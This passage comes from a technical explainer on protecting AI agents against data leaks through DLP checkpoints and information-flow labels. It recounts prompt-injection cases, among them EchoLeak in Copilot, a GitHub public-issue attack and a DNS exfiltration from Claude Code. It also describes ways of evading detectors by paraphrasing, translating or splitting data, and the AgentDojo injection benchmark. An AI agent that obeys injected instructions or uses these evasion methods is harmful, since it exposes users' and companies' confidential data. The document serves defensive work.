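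Other protections would have done little for these emails. Encryption would not have kept Copilot out of a user's own sent mail, because the person who encrypts a message always keeps the right to copy its text. Office365ITPros also recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot but doesn't apply to mailboxes.

A programming error, not an attack, defeated Copilot's label check. Customers can't inspect the vendor's code, but they can test the check. Office365ITPros sent a message labelled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. By then the fix had arrived, and Copilot acknowledged an internal reference but withheld its content. The same test on Sent Items would have revealed the fault earlier, and a company could repeat it regularly in every folder and application it cares about.

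### Tool calls

Before a tool call runs, software can check both what the agent is about to send and who will receive it. The tool call is therefore the best of the five places to stop the reply to the stranger, if the software can detect the salaries and has a rule about who may receive them.

Products for this checkpoint are fairly new. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes one that connects to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and to gateways that carry traffic between agents and models. According to Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations*, administrators can also use DLP policies to restrict how agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's agent management system, interact with data. Netskope's *Policy on Paper, Risk in Practice* reports that the company's DLP service can now inspect prompts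 in Claude Enterprise.

A tool call doesn't always contain the data it will move. If a coding agent writes a script that reads a customer table and uploads the contents, the tool call that starts the script may contain only the script's name. To detect the upload, data loss prevention software would have to examine the script or monitor what it does when it runs.

### Answers shown to the user

Checking an agent's answer helps when the reader shouldn't have the data, such as when a customer asks a shop's agent about her order and gets somebody else's address. It helps much less when the data leaves through a tool. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions. The attack succeeded in about 89 per cent of 480 runs, and checks on the agent's output missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. The agent used one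 small model with the secrets placed directly in its context, so the success rate may not apply to commercial products.

Data can also leave through an answer. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal data, and its answer could leak some of that data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said it had not affected any customers.

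A check on the employee's prompt would have found only an ordinary question. Excluding labelled files from retrieval would have reduced what Copilot could leak, but it could still have retrieved unlabelled internal documents. The outsider needed only an employee's email address, not an account at the company.

### Network traffic

Inspecting network traffic can catch transfers that the agent's own software doesn't report, including an upload by a script. But the company has to decrypt the traffic first, and its network equipment can't inspect the traffic of an agent that runs entirely in a vendor's cloud. Software that inspects only web requests would also miss the DNS lookup that carried secrets out of Claude Code.

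Network software can instead restrict where an agent may connect, without having to recognise sensitive data. Lan and colleagues found that controls such as a list of permitted domains were considerably more effective than defences in the prompt. Such a list can't stop a leak through a permitted service. An agent allowed to post to GitHub can still put private data in a public comment, and one allowed to use the company's mail server can still email it to a stranger.

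### Paraphrase, translation and splitting

Most DLP products look for data in particular forms, and language models routinely change those forms. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), published with the security company Netskope, argues that most organisations built their defences for data that stayed in recognisable forms.

Suppose the payroll file lists Maria Keller's salary as 62,400. If the agent copies that line into an email, a pattern for salary figures or exact matching against the payroll table can find it. If the agent writes that Maria earns "a little over sixty-two thousand", the figure is no longer there to match. A German translation would also get past a list of English keywords. If someone asks whether Maria earns more than Jonas, a "yes" from the agent can disclose something about both salaries.

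A language model used as a detector could recognise the paraphrase and the translation, but it would need the question and the source of the answer to determine what the "yes" discloses. Information flow control tracks where data came from, so it doesn't depend on the wording.

DLP can also miss data split across several messages, because each message alone may not contain enough to trigger a rule. An agent might send a list of employees in one email and a list of their salaries, in the same order, in the next. Neither email links a person to a salary, but anyone who has both can match them. In the experiment by Lan and colleagues, splitting secrets across several requests cut the measured leakage per request by 73 per cent and got past simple DLP.

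Passwords and card numbers are easier to protect than salaries because they are useful only if every character is correct. An agent that leaks one by mistake will probably copy it exactly, so pattern matching can often catch it. An attacker who expects data loss prevention can still have the agent split or disguise the password or number.

### Does DLP still stop accidents?

Defenders of DLP reply that most people who leak data aren't trying to evade a detector. An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot does not disguise the phone numbers. In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, cited by IT Brew, 32 per cent of those who used AI at work had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer knowing. Andrew Bales, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that DLP will have a place as long as people share data they shouldn't. Hillary Baron of the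 Cloud Security Alliance considers DLP "more relevant than ever", because data can now leave by more routes.

This is a good argument for checking what people type into prompts, but a weaker one for checking agents' outputs, because agents routinely paraphrase and summarise. If an agent includes a confidential sales forecast in a summary for the wrong person, the leak is accidental, but the detector may miss it because the wording has changed, as it might if an attacker had reworded the forecast deliberately.

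The evidence on how often DLP prevents leaks is thin. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, 16 per cent said DLP blocked their most significant incident before data left the organisation. According to IT Brew, just over a third of incidents were discovered only after the data had left.

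The 16 per cent figure covers only each respondent's most serious incident and leaves out respondents who reported no data loss, so it does not measure the share of all leaks that DLP stops. A company whose DLP blocks a pasted card number every day may not count those blocks as incidents. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, benefits from a low figure because it sells an alternative to rule-based DLP, which it calls "broken".

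Respondents chose generative AI as a risk for data theft more often than any other route, yet only 29 per cent could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to such tools. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a survey by Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The survey found that 70 per cent of organisations could not map how sensitive data flows across their AI systems, and 40 per cent had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. One reason may be that 53 per cent of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens, which makes it hard to tell whether a person or an agent sent a file.

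Poor records matter more when DLP only raises an alert. An agent can finish a transfer before anyone reads the alert, and investigators then need the log to find out what data left and who received it.

### Judging a whole session

Some newer products try to catch sensitive data split across actions by checking everything an agent has done in a session. Bedrock Data's Agent DLP, which connects to Claude Code and Codex, can look for a combination such as a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis, even if they appear separately. It can then mask one of them so that the full combination never appears.

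In a simple version of this method, C is the forbidden combination and mᵢ is the set of kinds of sensitive data in the agent's i-th message. Software that checks each message separately blocks message i only if it contains the whole combination:

C ⊆ mᵢ

Software that checks the session blocks message i if it completes the combination:

C ⊆ m₁ ∪ m₂ ∪ … ∪ mᵢ

If the agent sends the name, date of birth and diagnosis in that order in three messages, the separate checks allow all three, while the session check blocks the third. But this simple session check would also block the third message if the facts concerned three different patients. It would miss the combination if the agent sent the diagnosis in a new session, or if the detector failed to recognise "she has chemo on Thursdays" as health data.

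According to Help Net Security, Agent DLP also infers the business purpose of the user's request and compares the agent's actions with it. An agent asked to book a hotel has no obvious reason to open the payroll file, so this comparison could expose an injected instruction that no content rule covers. Bedrock Data's chief executive, Bruno Kurtic, says that in early deployments the riskiest activity often matched no existing policy. The announcement includes no independent test results and no explanation of how the product infers the purpose. If the product uses a language model that also reads the emails and web pages in the agent's context, an attacker could try to mislead that model too.

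Even correctly inferring the manager's purpose may not prevent the payroll leak, because she asked her agent to deal with her unanswered email, and replying to a stranger's question fits that purpose. To stop the reply, the software needs a rule about who may learn the salaries, and it must be able to trace the reply to the payroll file even if the agent has rewritten every figure.

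## Confidentiality and integrity labels and how they combine

Information flow control can trace the agent's reply to the payroll file because the file's confidentiality and integrity labels carry over to anything the agent derives from it. To apply these labels, the software needs rules for deciding which labels are stricter than others and which label to give a text drawn from two differently labelled sources. Computer scientists worked out general rules in the 1970s, while trying to protect military and government computers that many people shared.

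### Secrecy, integrity and the lattice

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, modelled a computer whose users had different clearances but shared one body of data. In their model, each running program has a clearance and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. Each file has a classification and its own set of categories. A program S may have access to a file O only if:

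clearance(S) ≥ classification(O) and categories(S) ⊇ categories(O)

The first condition is the same as the ceiling rule for tiers. The second means the program must have every category the file has. Categories let an organisation keep a personnel file and a legal file apart even if both are Confidential.

Bell and LaPadula proved that a system that starts out secure stays secure if every new access meets this condition. They also noticed that a program allowed to add text to a file could copy more highly classified information into it, where people with lower clearances could read it. A later report in the same series, Bell's *Secure Computer Systems* (1974), describes a rule against this called the *-property ("star property"). Any file a program writes to must be at least as highly classified as every file it is reading, and must have all of their categories. Under this rule, an agent with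 the Confidential payroll file open could not add a line to an Internal document.

Bell exempts trustworthy programs from the *-property if someone has demonstrated that they won't leak information in this way. This would be hard to demonstrate for a language-model agent, because an instruction in its context can change what it does. Bell also gives each program a current security level, so the system can make one comparison instead of checking every open file. A context label serves the same purpose for an agent.

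The Biba model, also from the mid-1970s, applies similar rules to prevent tampering. In its strict version, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and alter only data no more trustworthy than itself. In another version, the program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to the lowest level it has read, and it can no longer alter anything above that level. This is close to the rule David C repeats, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. Biba's levels for data, like NIST's integrity ratings, reflect the damage that sabotage could do. Labels for agents use similar flow rules but record where the data came from.

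Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) showed that many such schemes share a mathematical structure called a lattice. A lattice can represent four military levels, a set of categories or a combination of the two. Sandhu's tutorial *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) treats Denning's axioms as a theoretical foundation for models such as Bell and LaPadula's.

### Partial order and join

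A lattice starts with an order on the labels. The expression a ⊑ b means that data with label a may flow to a place with label b, because b is at least as restrictive. The order has three properties:

a ⊑ a

if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ c, then a ⊑ c

if a ⊑ b and b ⊑ a, then a = b

The first property lets data stay where it is. The second lets a program copy data directly from a to c if it may copy the data from a to b and then from b to c, because banning the direct copy would achieve nothing. The third means that no two different labels have the same effect.

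Mathematicians call such an order partial because it needn't rank every pair of labels. For example, a label that admits only the personnel department is neither stricter nor looser than one that admits only the legal department.

The join of two labels, written a ⊔ b, is the least restrictive label that respects both. Formally, it satisfies:

a ⊑ a ⊔ b and b ⊑ a ⊔ b

if a ⊑ c and b ⊑ c, then a ⊔ b ⊑ c

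The first line ensures that combined data is at least as restricted as each of its sources. The second ensures that the join is no stricter than necessary, so if both sources may go to c, their combination may too.

Because of this second line, aggregation is a problem for lattices as well as for tiers. If a person may receive each of two facts, they may also receive both together, so a lattice can't express a rule that permits either fact but not the pair. An employee allowed to see each of the three clues to the Leeds takeover could still receive an agent's summary of all three.

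### Two simple lattices and their product

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this structure to language-model agents. Its simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, public and secret, with public ⊑ secret. Anything derived from both public and secret data is secret.

The simplest integrity lattice also has two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. "Untrusted" is the higher label because, in this notation, a higher label means more restrictions. Trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the other way round. Anything derived from both is untrusted, so a single source paragraph from a stranger makes a whole summary untrusted.

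An agent needs both kinds of label, so Costa and colleagues combine them in pairs. The product of the two lattices has four labels:

- (trusted, public), such as the user's own request
- (untrusted, public), such as a page from the open web
- (trusted, secret), such as the payroll file
- (untrusted, secret), such as a job applicant's CV

The software joins each part of the pair separately. If an agent reads a web page and the payroll file, the result is:

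(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

Neither source had this label, because the web page contained no secrets and no stranger had written to the payroll file. The danger comes from combining them, so a check on either document alone would miss it.

### Reader sets

A label of "secret" doesn't indicate who may know the secret. Costa and colleagues therefore also use labels that list the people allowed to read the data. The join of two such labels is the intersection of the sets, because only someone entitled to read both sources should receive something derived from both. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then:

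{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A smaller set of readers is a stricter label, so for reader sets S and R, S ⊑ R means that every member of R is also in S.

Copilot's inheritance rule gives a summary of a personnel file and a legal file whichever label has the higher priority, even if that label admits people who may not read the other file. Reader sets solve this problem by intersecting the two files' sets of permitted readers, so only people entitled to read both files could open the summary. If the intersection is empty, nobody may receive it.

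Microsoft's example of Alex's inbox shows how this works in an agent. Priya's preview of the quarterly sales has the label {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's email asking about sales has the label {Alex, Marco}. Once the agent has read both, the label of any reply is:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent is therefore not allowed to send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply without involving Alex.

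The label {Alex} also stops the agent from replying to Priya, even just to thank her, because the reply might reveal something Marco wrote. The label covers everything that may have influenced the text, not just what the text contains.

Reader sets can also separate the payroll manager's legitimate messages from the leak. Suppose a departing employee, Maria, asks for her final payslip, and both her email and the payslip have the label {manager, Maria}. The agent may send her the payslip. If a stranger asks about salaries and the agent opens the full payroll file, which only the manager may read, the reply has the label {manager} and can't go to the stranger. Separating the two cases depends on the payroll system labelling each payslip separately. If the agent had to open the full file to find Maria's payslip, the software would block the reply to her too.

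An integrity label can also be the set of people who may have written to the data. The join of two such labels is their union, because anyone who could alter either source could have influenced the result.

### Two policies for tool calls

Labels have no effect until software checks them against a policy. Costa and colleagues set out two basic policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

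Trusted action applies to consequential tool calls, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. In the version by Costa and colleagues, the call may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all of its arguments are trusted. If ℓ₀ is the label on the choice of tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on the arguments, then:

integrity of (ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = trusted

Kolluri and colleagues apply the requirement only to arguments where trust matters. When an agent sends a message, for instance, the software could require a trusted recipient but allow a message body that draws on a web page.

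Permitted flow applies to tool calls that send data somewhere. If S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who can read whatever arrives at the destination, the call may go ahead only if:

R ⊆ S

For an email, R is the list of recipients. For a public comment, it is everybody.

The GitHub attack, in which a stranger used a public issue to extract content from a private repository, shows what each policy does. Microsoft has since worked with GitHub on software that labels data from public repositories "untrusted" and "public", and data from private repositories "trusted" and "private". The table shows how the two policies apply when an agent tries to post a public comment.

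| What the agent has read | Context label | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | (trusted, public) | Allows | Allows |
| The public issue | (untrusted, public) | Blocks | Allows |
| The private repository | (trusted, private) | Allows | Blocks |
| Both the issue and the private repository | (untrusted, private) | Blocks | Blocks |

Either policy would have stopped this attack without having to classify the issue as an attack. The policies differ in the middle rows.

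If permitted flow is the only policy, a stranger can still control the agent through an issue. The stranger could make the agent post an insult in the user's name or delete files, since neither action reveals a secret. Costa and colleagues say the policy limits the effect of prompt injection but doesn't prevent it.

With trusted action alone, the stranger can't trigger the comment, but the agent can still publish private code by mistake after reading only the private repository. Costa and colleagues reason that disclosures in a trusted context can be assumed intentional. That assumption is reasonable if the user asked for the disclosure, but less so if the model misunderstood the request. They acknowledge elsewhere that models make such mistakes even when all the data is trusted.

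Requiring both policies gives the strongest protection, but it would stop an agent from answering a public issue with public information, an ordinary task for a coding assistant. Kolluri and colleagues therefore require only one of the two for tools that send data out. In the table, this rule blocks the comment only in the last row.

The weaker rule can let accidental leaks through. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows any message that the agent composes in a trusted context. Otherwise, it checks that every member of the channel may read the message. If some may not, it asks the user. If a company used a similar policy for email and treated all mail from colleagues as trusted, Alex's agent could send Marco the sales figures. A company that is as worried about mistakes as about attacks should require permitted flow for its most sensitive data and let a person approve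 exceptions.

Some tools that appear only to read data also send it out, as a web search does with its query. Microsoft suggests that software could block these tools unless all their arguments are public. This rule would have stopped Anna's agent from searching for a hotel for Jonas once his travel request was in the context, even if the query was only "step-free hotels Lisbon".

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

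The last row of the table corresponds to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the dangerous combination in an agent of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The context label (untrusted, private) means that the first two are already present, and posting the comment would add the third.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a design rule based on a similar list. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally.

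Developers can apply either idea when choosing an agent's tools, without any software to track labels. Labels are more precise because they depend on what the agent has actually read. A coding assistant that can read issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and post comments has all three of Meta's properties, so it would need supervision under the Rule of Two. With labels, the assistant can work unsupervised on a public repository, and the software intervenes only if the assistant opens a private one and then tries to post publicly.

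The Rule of Two allows an agent to read strangers' messages and change files if it has no access to anything sensitive, because it then has only two of the properties. Trusted action is stricter, since it would still block the agent from making a consequential change after reading a stranger's message. Blocking the change is safer if the files matter, but it might prevent the agent from doing its job.

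### Company labels as a lattice

An organisation's existing limits can fit the same structure. Suppose a company gives each document a label with three parts: its tier, the regulated categories it contains and the regions where the company may process it. Denning describes close precedents for the first two parts. One of her examples attaches a subset of {medical, financial, criminal} to each record, and another combines levels with categories.

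| Part of the label | Join | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | The higher tier | A summary may contain the more sensitive material |
| Regulated categories | Union | It may contain every kind of data found in either source |
| Permitted regions | Intersection | A region must be acceptable for both sources |

Suppose an agent reads an employee's sick note, which the company may process in the EU or the US, and a staff rota, which a contract confines to the EU. The sick note is Confidential and contains health data, while the rota is Internal and, by the company's reckoning, contains no regulated data. Their join is:

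(Confidential, {health}, {EU, US}) ⊔ (Internal, {}, {EU}) = (Confidential, {health}, {EU})

The summary gets its tier (Confidential) and category (health) from the sick note and its region (EU only) from the rota. Before each tool call, software can check that the destination accepts Confidential data, is approved for health data and would process the summary only in the EU. A US service approved for confidential health data could have received the sick note but can't receive the summary.

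If the agent also reads a document that the company may process only in China, the set of regions becomes empty, and no destination may receive text drawn from all three. Using separate agents for the two jurisdictions would avoid this.

The mapping leaves out some of the law. The label {health} doesn't distinguish using a sick note to arrange sick pay from using it to decide on a promotion. The company would have to add permitted purposes to the label, or limit each agent to one purpose. A join also never removes a category. A count of sick days across ten thousand employees keeps the label {health} until someone makes an exception, even if the count reveals nothing about any individual employee.

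Company labels also usually omit integrity. A hospital might give every referral letter the label (Confidential, {health}, {EU}), whether the letter came from a known doctor or from an attacker who invented a patient. The software could enforce all three parts of that label correctly and still let an instruction in the attacker's letter change a prescription.

The hospital could add an integrity label based on the source, such as "untrusted" for everything that arrives from outside. Microsoft similarly suggests labeling anything from an agent's tool that reaches the outside world "untrusted" by default. But if a receptionist pastes an outside letter into the hospital's own records, the text appears to come from a trusted system. In the same way, an employee might paste a customer's email into an issue in a private GitHub repository, and the software would then label the issue "trusted".

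## Carrying labels through the agent loop

Taint tracking is the usual way to carry a label from a source, such as the payroll file, to whatever an agent derives from it. Software updates the labels as the agent works and checks them at each sink, a tool call that sends data out or carries out an action.

### The labelled loop

Costa and colleagues add taint tracking to the ordinary agent loop. Their software maintains a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the agent's context. In the simplest version, each round has five steps:

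1. The software adds the newest message to the context and joins the message's label to the context label. By default, the user's request and the developer's standing instructions count as trusted and public.
2. The software sends the context to the model, and the model's output inherits the context label.
3. If the output is a tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit that label too.
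4. The software checks the call against the policy and runs it only if it passes.
5. The software labels the tool's result, which becomes the newest message in the next round.

In step 5, let ℓ₀ be the label on the choice of tool, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels on the arguments, and s₁ to sₘ the labels on any stored data the tool may read. The result gets the label:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ ⊔ s₁ ⊔ … ⊔ sₘ

Anything the tool writes to storage also gets this label. If the agent copies a salary into a notes file and opens the file an hour later, the salary is still restricted.

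Ordinary software computes each tool call's label from the sources, so an injected instruction can change which call the model requests but not the label on that call. When a call fails the policy check, the software can abandon the task. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues instead told the model that the policy had blocked the call, so that it could try something else.

Their loop checks tool calls but treats answers to the user as harmless. EchoLeak showed that an answer can leak data too. Microsoft suggests treating a link in an answer as a public channel unless it leads to an approved host, so that the policy for tool calls would also cover such leaks.

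### Why the output inherits every label

In an ordinary program, a line of code might add a price and a tax to get a total. Software that tracks labels can use that line to determine that the total depends on those two values and not on the customer's address. A language model, by contrast, produces each word from the whole context, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of the context shaped the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of all the inputs.

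Asking the model which sources it used doesn't solve the problem, because its answer comes from the same context and an attacker's text may have influenced it too.

A tracking method is sound if it never gives an output a looser label than the output's real sources require. Having each output inherit the labels of all its inputs is sound for data that the agent copies or rewrites, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. The resulting label is also often much stricter than necessary.

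### Label creep

In label creep, the context label tightens as an agent reads more, until the software blocks useful, harmless actions. Suppose that, in one request, the payroll manager asks her agent to look up when a restaurant opens on Friday, find a free hour in the team calendar, check that Maria's payslip includes her overtime, and email Maria and Jonas the time of the team lunch.

| Step | Label of what the agent reads | Context label afterwards |
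|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the manager's request | (trusted, everyone) | (trusted, everyone) |
| 2. Read the restaurant's web page | (untrusted, everyone) | (untrusted, everyone) |
| 3. Read the team calendar | (trusted, {manager, Maria, Jonas}) | (untrusted, {manager, Maria, Jonas}) |
| 4. Open Maria's payslip | (trusted, {manager, Maria}) | (untrusted, {manager, Maria}) |
| 5. Try to email Maria and Jonas | Notice that the call was blocked | (untrusted, {manager, Maria}) |

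The email would have read "Lunch is at one on Friday". The email fails the trusted-action policy because the agent has read a web page, and it fails the permitted-flow policy because Jonas isn't allowed to read the payslip. The software can't detect that the payslip had no effect on the message.

If the agent had sent the email before opening the payslip, the permitted flow policy would have allowed it, since Maria and Jonas are both allowed to read the calendar. Microsoft therefore proposes telling agents about the labels and policies so they can plan actions that won't be blocked. The manager could also use separate agents for the lunch and the payslip.

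In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the structure of agent systems and measured how much the labels reduced the systems' usefulness. The loss depended heavily on the number of components and how tools were divided among them. Some structural features tracked the loss closely, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. No design eliminated the loss, and they conclude that systems also need ways to relax labels.

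### AgentDojo and the cost of label creep

Most of the figures on how labels affect agents come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The version Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, and 36 injection tasks, which are goals an attacker wants the agent to achieve.

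The benchmark attacks an agent by placing an instruction in data that the agent will read during a user task. In the "tool knowledge" attack, the attacker knows which tools the agent has and spells out the calls it should make. Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. Small programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, which gives a task completion rate, and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, which gives an attack success rate. These programs sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call, so Costa and colleagues also checked the reported successes by hand.

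AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They inferred the permitted readers from the tasks, for example by letting an email's sender and recipients read it. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. These labels allow a clean test of enforcement, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so its labels will be less accurate.

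With GPT-4o as the model and no attack under way, the simple labelled loop completed these shares of the user tasks:

| Environment | No policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

Average completion across the four environments fell from about 84 to 42 per cent. It did not fall in Travel, because many of the tasks there use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. The three-point rise in Travel is within the variation between runs.

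A more capable model might recover some of this loss by reading less. In one Slack task, an agent listed all the channels even though the user had named the one she wanted, which needlessly made its context untrusted. But in many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The payment then depends on untrusted text, so even a perfect record of what influenced the call would not make it trusted.

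*SPA* describes an agent whose planner, the part that decides which tools to call, writes a complete plan before any tool runs and never reads the results. Labels therefore attach to individual values rather than to one growing context. Even so, turning on label checks cut task completion on AgentDojo from 53 to 29 per cent, mainly because legitimate plans passed outside data to tools that required trusted input.

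### Tracking influence more finely

Several research groups have tried to reduce label creep by working out which inputs mattered to the output. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, October 2024) describes an early attempt. The method looks for a smaller set of inputs that yields an equally good output, then generates the output again from that set alone. In the lunch example, the email would be just as good without the payslip, so the software would drop the payslip and the label would be (untrusted, {manager, Maria, Jonas}). The email would then pass the permitted-flow policy but still fail the trusted-action policy, because the time of the lunch depends on the restaurant's web page.

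One tested version of the method supplies selected documents in the prompt, and another uses a model that looks up similar examples. In more than 85 per cent of cases, the method gave a looser label than a baseline that asked the model to predict the label itself. That figure doesn't measure how often the looser label was right. The model writes the final output without the dropped inputs, so it can't copy from them. But the software uses those inputs to choose what to drop, so they could still influence that choice, and the label doesn't record this.

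The method also takes a lot of computation. According to *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the simplest version must try every combination of inputs, and even an optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice of four to six levels. *RTBAS* also notes that the method can't control tool calls by itself, because it labels a response without checking the label against any policy.

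Zhong and colleagues' system uses a screener to pick out the parts of the context needed for the next step. It masks the rest before passing the context to the agent's model, so the output inherits only the labels of the parts that remain. If the resulting call would still break the policy, the system asks the user.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. The first uses a second language model to judge which passages are relevant. The second is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much harder the output would be to predict if a given word were missing. A small open model, OPT-125m, can compute these scores for agents that run on GPT-4o or Claude. They examined 3,424 pairs of tool calls and earlier passages. When a call did not depend on the passage, between 74 and 86 per cent of the scores were below 0.2. When it did, 14 per cent were below 0.2 for GPT-4o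 and 44 per cent for Claude, so a simple cut-off at 0.2 would have missed many real dependencies in Claude's calls.

On AgentDojo, the system stopped every attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2 per cent of task completion. On a second benchmark, which Zhong and colleagues wrote to test accidental leaks, it protected confidential data as well as an ideal screener would. In all but one task, it also ran the same calls without asking the user as the ideal screener would.

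Masking makes the screener's mistakes safer. If the screener wrongly discards the payslip, the agent may fail to check Maria's overtime, but it can't leak a payslip it never saw. The screener is still vulnerable because it reads everything, including the attacker's text. A malicious web page might cause it to mask the manager's instruction not to spend more than £200, and the label on the resulting booking would not show the page's influence.

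Other methods measure how much a passage influences the output. *GIF* (2026) slightly alters the model's numerical representation of each passage and measures how much the output probabilities change. If they barely change, the passage carries little information into the output. This replaces one label for the whole prompt with a measurement for each passage, but someone must still decide how much influence is too much. That is hard because a small amount of information can matter a great deal. For example, a single yes or no can reveal whether Maria earns more than Jonas.

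*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) compares the proposed output with the restricted records instead. A separate model receives both and returns only "safe" or "blocked", because an explanation might itself leak information. This checker could confirm that the lunch email reveals nothing from the payslip. It could also make mistakes, and an attacker may have added text to a record to mislead it.

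*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that examines an agent's log after the agent has finished. For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint looks for traces of earlier untrusted data in the arguments. It first searches for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning in the whole source or in parts of it. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained only neutral text.

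Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, untrusted data reached or influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. A baseline modelled on Costa and colleagues' system detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The false alarms are expected from a method that treats everything as connected, but the misses are surprising, because a loop that labels the whole context should flag nearly every call that follows an untrusted read in the same session. The baseline flagged nothing in four frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses, so the gap may partly reflect how Cai and colleagues set up the baseline.

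NeuroTaint does not claim to be sound, and it missed 13 real flows, ten of them because repeated paraphrasing or storage had blurred the connection with the source. It also can't block anything, because it works on finished runs. It is better suited to investigating incidents and finding sinks that a policy should cover. At an average of a quarter of a second per step, it is fast enough for a company to run on every log.

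A method that finds most data flows may be good enough for accidental leaks, but a high average detection rate gives much less assurance against attackers, who can keep rewording their text until one version gets past. The conservative label still applies when data is copied or reworded, which is why the first products use it.

### Labels in products

As of 2026, labelled agents are available to developers but still experimental. Microsoft's prototypes send labels through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. They put the labels in the protocol's field for extra metadata in tool calls and results. A label can apply to a whole result or to one part of it, and it can list individual readers. Software that doesn't support the labels ignores them, so old and new tools can work together. The labels aren't yet part of the standard, but Microsoft plans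 to propose them to the MCP community.

GitHub's MCP server attaches its labels for public and private repositories only if a developer turns the feature on, and it gives each result a single overall label. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental flag called FIDES_IFC, named after the FIDES system by Costa and colleagues. With the flag on, the agent keeps a context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call.

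So far, Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools on the GitHub MCP server. A developer who sees it block a public comment might therefore assume that the code is safe, even though the agent can still send the same code through a tool that has no policy. The attack on Claude Code exploited a similar gap, since the software guarded many commands but not ping.

Microsoft also offers an open-source gateway that adds labels to other vendors' tools. For each tool, a developer has to define the structure of its results, write a function that computes the results' labels, and choose or write a policy. This is manageable for ten tools but a lot of work for several hundred.

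Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced a security module for companies that build their own agents with Microsoft's Agent Framework. The module works only in Python so far. It ranks confidentiality in three levels: public, private and user identity, which covers personal data and passwords. Because the levels don't specify who may read the data, Maria's and Jonas's payslips would have the same label, and the ranking alone couldn't stop the agent from sending Maria's payslip to Jonas.

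Tools that developers forget to label are a more general problem. According to the May announcement, the module treats an unlabeled tool's output as trusted and public. Microsoft now documents the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity, because the software will keep the output away from sensitive actions, but not for confidentiality. If someone connects a payroll database and forgets the label, the module treats the salaries as public and may let the agent post them. Developers can change the default to private, but the module will then block more calls.

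*APPA* stores the known part of a label together with a list of sources whose labels are still unresolved, so the software can distinguish data marked public from data nobody has assessed.

Microsoft's module also has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Before turning on blocking, a company can run this mode during normal work and count the calls the policy would have stopped, which would show how much label creep to expect.

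### Summaries and later sessions

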